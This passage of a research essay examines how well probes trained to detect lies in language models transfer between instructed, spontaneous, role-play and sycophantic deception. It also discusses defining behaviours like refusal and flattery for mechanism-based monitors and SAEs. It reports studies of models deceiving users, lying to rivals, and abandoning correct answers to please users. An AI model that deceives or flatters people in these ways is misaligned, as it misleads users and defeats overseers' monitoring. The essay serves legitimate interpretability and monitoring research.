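| Replies that repeat or contradict information in the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false facts | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
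| True and false facts, including cases where the instruction is to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first two probes drop below chance once the prompt is the same. In the last column, the model must answer in square brackets, and the choice is between "(13)", which is correct, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows the instruction. The four older probes in the table nearly always score the wrong answer as more truthful.

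This may also explain a mistake that Natarajan and colleagues describe. When Gemma played a Boeing spokesperson under instructions to protect the company, it gave a truthful answer about the 737 MAX that went against its role, and the default probe flagged the answer as deceptive.

Von Klinski and colleagues propose the last probe in the table. Its training included examples where obeying meant answering falsely, so its perfect score in the final column is expected, and its success with the characters is better evidence. Other shortcuts probably remain. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the bracket test and two similar ones, but scored 0.171 when the characters' true and false answers shared a prompt.

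### Two readings of failed transfer

A probe may detect one kind of lie but not another because the model uses different mechanisms for the two, or because one of the datasets is mislabeled and doesn't contain lies in the intended sense.

In the character test, a probe's score depends on whether role-play is labeled as lying. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant would say, because a user sees the same falsehood whatever the reason for it. But if role-play isn't lying, a probe is correct not to flag a model playing a flat-earther, and its low score comes from mistaken labels.

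*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which part of the failure can be calculated. In one of its test sets, the user tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, and a true statement counts as a lie because the user expected a false one. A probe trained on these labels scored about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements. Swapping the two labels would reverse the probe and turn 0.28 into 0.72. So the definition explains why the original score is below chance, but not why the reversed score is still below the 0.95 or more that probes reached on the kind of statement they were trained on.

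Their results on sycophancy are better evidence for different mechanisms. Probes trained on definitions, facts, logic and fiction worked well on one another's data but poorly on sycophantic lies, where the model abandons its own answer for one preferred by a user who claims expertise. In Llama-70B, the score on sycophantic lies fell from 0.74 before chat training to 0.62 after it. The labeling rule was the same for both versions, so the drop suggests that chat training changed something in the model.

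But the rule assumes that the model still believes its first answer. Shapira and colleagues' account of factual sycophancy would allow that a user's claim to have a doctorate persuaded the model. If so, the new answer is an honest revision, and a probe for known falsehoods should not flag it.

Comparisons of instructed and spontaneous deception support a mixed view. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, studied Llama-3.1-70B in scenarios that either told it to deceive or only gave it a reason to. Probes trained on spontaneous deception were 98.0% accurate on instructed deception. In the other direction, the best accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 93.4% for a probe trained on spontaneous examples. (These figures give honest and deceptive replies equal weight.)

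The probes transferred poorly when Luikham used them to separate fabrication, omission and honesty. A probe trained on instructed examples correctly classified 99.5% of the honest spontaneous replies but only 16.4% of the fabrications and 39.3% of the omissions. A probe that detected only an instruction to deceive would give similar results, because the spontaneous prompts contain none. But it could not have reached 89.3% on the simpler task, so the probe seems to have detected something else that the two settings share. The labels also came from different sources, since the instruction determined them in the instructed setting and another language model judged the replies in the spontaneous setting.

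A probe can also fail to transfer because of its training examples, even when all the labels are correct. In Jayabahu's main experiment, a model learned to tell a secret bit, 0 or 1, to an ally and the opposite to a rival. With allies, the true answer is always the answer that the game requires, so a probe trained only on those cases could be following either. For Gemma-2-9B, such a probe scored 0.006 on conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the information was still there, and the first probe's low score does not show that the model had hidden the truth. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may have read a stored copy of the bit, because the prompt stated it outright.

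Ying and colleagues similarly found that a probe trained on all their kinds of truth and lying together worked on every kind. They conclude that a general direction exists and that training on one kind fails to find it. But a general direction doesn't imply a general mechanism. Vennemeyer and colleagues argued for sycophancy that a direction found on a mixture can overlap with several separate ones. Ying and colleagues also suggest that their general direction may be a sum of specific ones, and their steering results fit this possibility. On factual questions, most of the specific directions slightly increased Llama-8B's preference for correct answers, while the general direction slightly reduced it.

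The evidence that probes fail because of bad labels or misleading training examples is strongest for instructed lies and role-play, where changing the comparison removed much of the failure for some probes. The case for several mechanisms is strongest for sycophantic lies, but it depends on an assumption about belief that nobody has checked. A fairer test would use agents whose actions reveal what they believe, such as one that tells a user an account is empty and then transfers money out of it. If a probe trained on one dataset of such lies failed on another, and both datasets included true and false statements after the same prompts, wrong labels would be a much less plausible explanation for the failure.

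## Revising a definition in light of the findings

Refusal, sycophancy and deception each turned out to cover several behaviors, and some of these seem to have separate mechanisms. Researchers can then keep the original definition because it serves a purpose, or revise it to match the mechanisms. They can also decompose the model before naming any behavior.

### Starting from the purpose

A company that wants to keep its model from helping with weapons cares whether a reply contains usable help. It can define refusal as withholding that help, regardless of whether the model recognized the harm, lacked the facts or misread the request. Several mechanisms may produce such refusals, but the definition still identifies the replies that matter to the company. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) similarly would judge a way of dividing up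 a network by how well it helps people understand, predict and change the model, rather than by whether it matches a single true structure.

In 2025 Neel Nanda and colleagues proposed judging methods by their results on test tasks, chosen so that success would mean progress toward an ultimate goal. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, object that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out internal explanations that would pass the test but fail at the goal. Lie-detection probes that detected the instruction to lie, rather than the lie itself, had this problem.

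This objection is more about the evidence for a monitor than about the definition. The company can keep defining refusal by the harm and test its monitor on kinds of harmful reply that were not in the training data. How much the company needs to know about the mechanism depends on what it wants to do. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a classifier can work with any description of the activations in which a flat boundary separates the two classes, but that editing a model's knowledge requires identifying individual parts.

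A behavior category that mixes several mechanisms is harder to detect reliably. Suppose a behavior has four mechanisms and the company builds a detector for each, with a false alarm rate of 1%. If the errors are independent, at least one detector will wrongly flag 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%, of replies that don't show the behavior. A single detector trained on the mixture avoids this buildup of false alarms but may work only for the most common mechanism.

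### Letting the mechanism correct the category

Biologists have often changed their minds about what they were explaining. Shagrir and Bechtel describe several cases in *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*. They call this change "reconstituting" the phenomenon, a term from Bechtel and Robert Richardson's 1993 book. For example, researchers in biochemical genetics set out to explain how genes produce an organism's traits, but by 1941 George Beadle and Edward Tatum were describing genes as involved in making enzymes instead.

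In 1983 Mishkin, Ungerleider and Macko described two pathways beyond the brain's first visual area, one for identifying objects and one for locating them. Shagrir and Bechtel treat this as the discovery that vision has at least two components. But in 1995 Milner and Goodale argued that the second pathway identifies possibilities for action, so tracing the pathway had not settled what it was for.

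Sometimes researchers drop a phenomenon altogether. For about a century, they tried to explain how animals generate heat. They stopped around 1930, when they recognized that heat is a waste product that animals cannot use to do work, and turned to ATP, the molecule that stores usable energy. Animal heat was still real and measurable, but it no longer seemed to be the phenomenon whose mechanism they needed to find.

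Neuroscientists and philosophers disagree about how far such revisions should go. Burnston (2022), in *Cognitive Ontologies, Task Ontologies, and Explanation in Cognitive Neuroscience*, asks whether everyday categories such as perception, emotion, memory and attention correspond to distinct mechanisms in the brain, or whether scientists should revise or even abandon them. For instance, psychologists test memory both by having people memorize a list of words and by having them recall a childhood experience. These tasks activate partly different brain regions, so someone who favors revision might conclude that "memory" covers two different things.

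*Cognitive ontology and the search for neural mechanisms* (Francken, Slors and Craver, 2022) replies that evidence about the brain can't settle such questions alone. Its main example is response inhibition, the ability to hold back an action. In the stop-signal task, people press a key when they see a face, unless a stop signal appears. In the Simon task, they have to press a button on the side opposite a stimulus. To find out whether the two tasks measure the same capacity, a researcher might check whether they use the same neural mechanism.

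But no two mechanisms are identical in every cell, so the researcher has to decide which differences matter. A lodestone and an electromagnet are the same kind of thing if only the alignment of their electron spins matters, but not if it also matters how the spins became aligned. The researcher also has to decide where a mechanism ends, such as whether an electromagnet includes its power supply. Neuroscientists often draw the boundary by comparing brain activity during a task with activity at rest or in a control task. The control determines which differences remain, as a corrupted prompt does in a circuit search. The researcher therefore needs an idea of the capacity to identify the mechanism, even though the mechanism was supposed to provide that idea.

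Francken and colleagues call this circle the "cycle of kinds" and argue that it isn't vicious, because researchers can come back with a different task than they started with. For example, expectations might help vision by suppressing expected signals or by sharpening them. These count as one mechanism in a coarse description but two in a detailed one. A 2012 experiment used sounds to create expectations about visual patterns, and its results favored sharpening. The study of temperature likewise began with the feeling of hotness and gradually moved away from it.

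Research on refusal has gone through this cycle once. Arditi and colleagues found a single direction for refusal. Zhao and colleagues then used different prompts to separate harmfulness from refusal, so the revision was not circular.

Francken and colleagues acknowledge that the cycle could end with tasks, categories and mechanisms that fit one another well while a better arrangement goes unnoticed. In *How to build a cognitive ontology*, Francken (2025) later proposes building categories from tasks by looking for the best way to organize behavior, which gives narrower concepts that depend more on context. For sycophancy, this approach might replace the general word with descriptions such as "drops a correct answer after an objection".

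### Taking a model apart without a task

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to describe another model's activations. It converts an activation a into a much longer list of numbers z, most of them zero, and then uses z to build a copy, â, of the original. In a common version, training minimizes

|a − â|² + λ Σ |zᵢ|,

where the first term penalizes errors in the copy and the second penalizes using many features. Each entry of z is a feature with its own direction in activation space, and researchers name it by reading the texts on which it is active. The training doesn't require a target behavior, a comparison case or a labeling rule.

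Parameter decomposition divides up the weights instead. Since training writes mechanisms into the weights, *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) reports, it is natural to look for them there. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, approximate each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ,

where piece c reads the activation along the vector v_c and writes its output along u_c. Together with a correction term, the pieces must add up to the original weights. The model should also need as few of them as possible on any one input, and the rest must be removable in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output much.

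The phrase "in any combination" matters because parts can take over for each other, as the name movers in GPT-2 small and their replacements do. At least one of them then has to count as needed, even if the model can do without either one alone. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) had tried random combinations of removals on toy models in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. The newer method searches for the most damaging combinations and trains the pieces to withstand them.

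Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, about half as many as GPT-2 small. They compared the pieces with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but imitate what a layer does. The pieces gave a better balance between accuracy and the number of active parts, and were about as easy to interpret. In attention layers they typically spanned several heads, which suggests that circuits made of whole heads may not match the model's own divisions. The researchers also edited the model by hand to change how it predicts emotions. They called the approach "more-or-less ready" for larger models in the post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. But success on a small model of general text is weak evidence about how the method would handle flattery in a chat assistant.

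### Where the choices return

An SAE's training data limits which features it can separate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that, without further assumptions, an SAE cannot reliably tell apart two features that always occur together. Suppose an assistant compliments the user whenever it agrees, and never otherwise. Researchers who train an SAE on its replies can't count on finding separate features for praise and agreement.

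The loss also involves choices. Researchers set λ, or fix the number of active features directly, and they set the total number of features, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes from the unknown number that the model really has. These settings can create categories. Suppose agreeing adds a vector u to the activation and praising adds a vector v, where u and v have length 1 and are at right angles. An SAE with a feature for each represents a reply that does both as u + v, so the zᵢ sum to 1 + 1 = 2. If there is room for a third feature that points along u + v, the SAE can represent the same reply with that feature alone, and the sum is only √2, or about 1.41. Adding a feature for "agreement with praise" therefore lowers the penalty, even though agreeing and praising have separate effects in this model.

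Features also differ between SAEs. In a 2025 study by Leask and colleagues, about a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, take this as evidence that SAEs do not recover a model's true features. Williams and colleagues question whether there is one true set, because SAEs of different sizes could give coarser and finer descriptions of the same model.

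That reply does not cover differences between SAEs of the same size. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), training the same SAE twice on the same data and model can yield different concepts. More data helps, but *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that an SAE can reconstruct activations well while its features are not yet reproducible. Groups of features may be more stable. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that separately trained SAEs can have different individual features that occupy the same subspaces.

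Finally, researchers have to match the parts to a behavior. When Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues traced circuits through the parts, they chose particular behaviors, such as predicting a gendered possessive pronoun and closing a bracket. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, draw a similar lesson from projects to map all of the brain's connections. Supporters expected regularities in the wiring to reveal how the brain thinks, but researchers still needed assumptions about which parts and functions to examine.

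Making these choices late still has two advantages. If the parts exist before anyone names a behavior, nobody can have fitted them to that behavior, and researchers can use the same parts to compare many behaviors.

### Monitoring a model for flattery

Suppose a company runs a writing assistant and wants to know when the assistant flatters users, a form of sycophancy. The company's initial definition affects what its monitor can detect.

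| Approach | What the monitor measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Start from the harm | How much higher the model rates a text when the user claims to have written it | Undeserved praise that the model gives to everyone |
| Follow the mechanism | Activity along a separate direction for each kind of flattery that has its own mechanism | Whether the praise was deserved; rare kinds with no clear mechanism |
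| Decompose first | Activity of the features that researchers have labeled as flattery | Criticism that the model leaves out |

The harm might be that users submit weak work because the assistant overrated it. If the assistant gives a story 8 out of 10 when the user says they wrote it and 6 when the user says a stranger did, the difference of 2 reasonably measures flattery. But if it gives the story 8 in both cases and experienced editors give it 5, the difference is 0 even though the user is just as misled. The company would need the editors' ratings as a second comparison. Its definition would also exclude remarks such as "Great question!" unless they change what users think of their work.

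To base its definition on the mechanism, the company could collect examples of compliments, inflated ratings and omitted criticism, compute a direction for each, and test whether each direction also detects the other two behaviors. Vennemeyer and colleagues' results suggest that compliments might separate from the rest. If they do, the company could report them separately. The tests would also show which cases each detector is likely to fail on.

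Deserved and undeserved praise may well use the same mechanism, because they differ in the quality of the user's work. A definition revised to match the mechanism would then treat flattery and honest praise as one behavior, and the monitor would flag accurate praise for a good novel. The company should reject this revision, since the difference matters to users whether or not the model represents it. If the model does represent the quality of the work, a better monitor would compare that assessment with the praise in the reply.

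An SAE trained on the assistant's conversations might reveal a feature that nobody thought to test, such as one that is active when users mention how long they spent on a draft. But to decide whether this feature belongs in the monitor, the company would have to check it against replies already labeled as flattery, and labeling them requires a definition. Omitted criticism is especially hard to find this way, because researchers name features from the text on which they are active, and the missing criticism does not appear in that text.

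This company should define flattery by the harm it causes, because users will judge the monitor by whether it catches misleading praise. Studies of mechanisms, whether or not they start from a chosen task, are more useful for deciding how many detectors to build and which cases to test them on.

### What recent position papers ask for

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that standards for claims about mechanisms are still changing. Most of the proposed standards concern the search for a mechanism and take the behavior as given.

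Williams and colleagues' call for more behavioral evidence is the clearest exception. They want researchers to map unexpected behavior in edge cases and patterns of breakdown, as well as measure benchmark success. Before anyone looks inside the model, such work can show that a behavior needs a different description. The company might find, for instance, that its assistant overrates first novels but not business letters.

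Lin and Liu ask authors to say whether a claim is causal, list the assumptions behind it, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed. For activation patching, they list the assumptions that the circuit includes every route to the behavior, that patching does not activate dormant routes, and that the output measure reflects the property of interest. Only the last concerns the definition of the behavior. When they sketch how Wang and colleagues could have met this standard for IOI, they propose testing the assumptions about routes but not the one about the measure.

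Their evidence that researchers neglect such assumptions is also weaker than it looks. They report that none of 30 papers had a section on these assumptions, but the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not have seen a section in the main text. A smaller audit of ten papers did search the main text and also found no such section, though six of the papers partly discussed their assumptions.

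Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to state exactly what quantity they are estimating, which interventions are involved, and which rival explanations the evidence cannot rule out. They judged that about half of 186 claims in 50 papers could be read as stronger than the evidence supported, though this depends on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes". In the flattery case, an accurate probe would show that flattery can be read from the activations, and steering would show that changing the activations changes how often the model flatters. Neither result would show that a particular reply would have been honest without the steered signal.

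Stating the quantity makes part of the definition explicit, namely the prompts and the output measure, but it does not settle the labeling rule. Joshi and colleagues' refusal example begins with prompts already labeled by whether the model refused.

Hu and colleagues ask researchers to define precisely what they want to explain and to consider how far each result depends on how they measured it. Their other principles concern the search for a mechanism. For example, researchers should check whether the model uses the information found in a component, and work out what the component does instead of only showing that it matters. Researchers are meant to repeat the procedure, but they mainly revise their choice of neurons, features or circuits as the unit of explanation. In Francken and colleagues' cycle, researchers also revise the tasks and the capacity.

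Requirements for stability and causal validity mostly test the search for a mechanism rather than the definition of the behavior. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four families of methods on whether they are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and none meets all three standards. Probes pass on reproducibility, unlike SAEs, but two teams that use the same faulty labels can get the same probe, so reproducibility does not protect against a bad definition. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) argues that researchers need matched intervention tests before they assign a meaningful role to an attention head, even if the behavior depends on the head and information can be read from it. Such tests can show that a head does not do what its name suggests, but they cannot show whether the definition of "flattery" should include omitted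 criticism.

Researchers could publish the rule they use to label a behavior, repeat the analysis under another reasonable rule, and say in advance what result would make them revise the definition. For example, they could commit to reporting inflated ratings and omitted criticism as separate behaviors if, after people have checked the labels for both, a probe trained on one does no better than chance at detecting the other.
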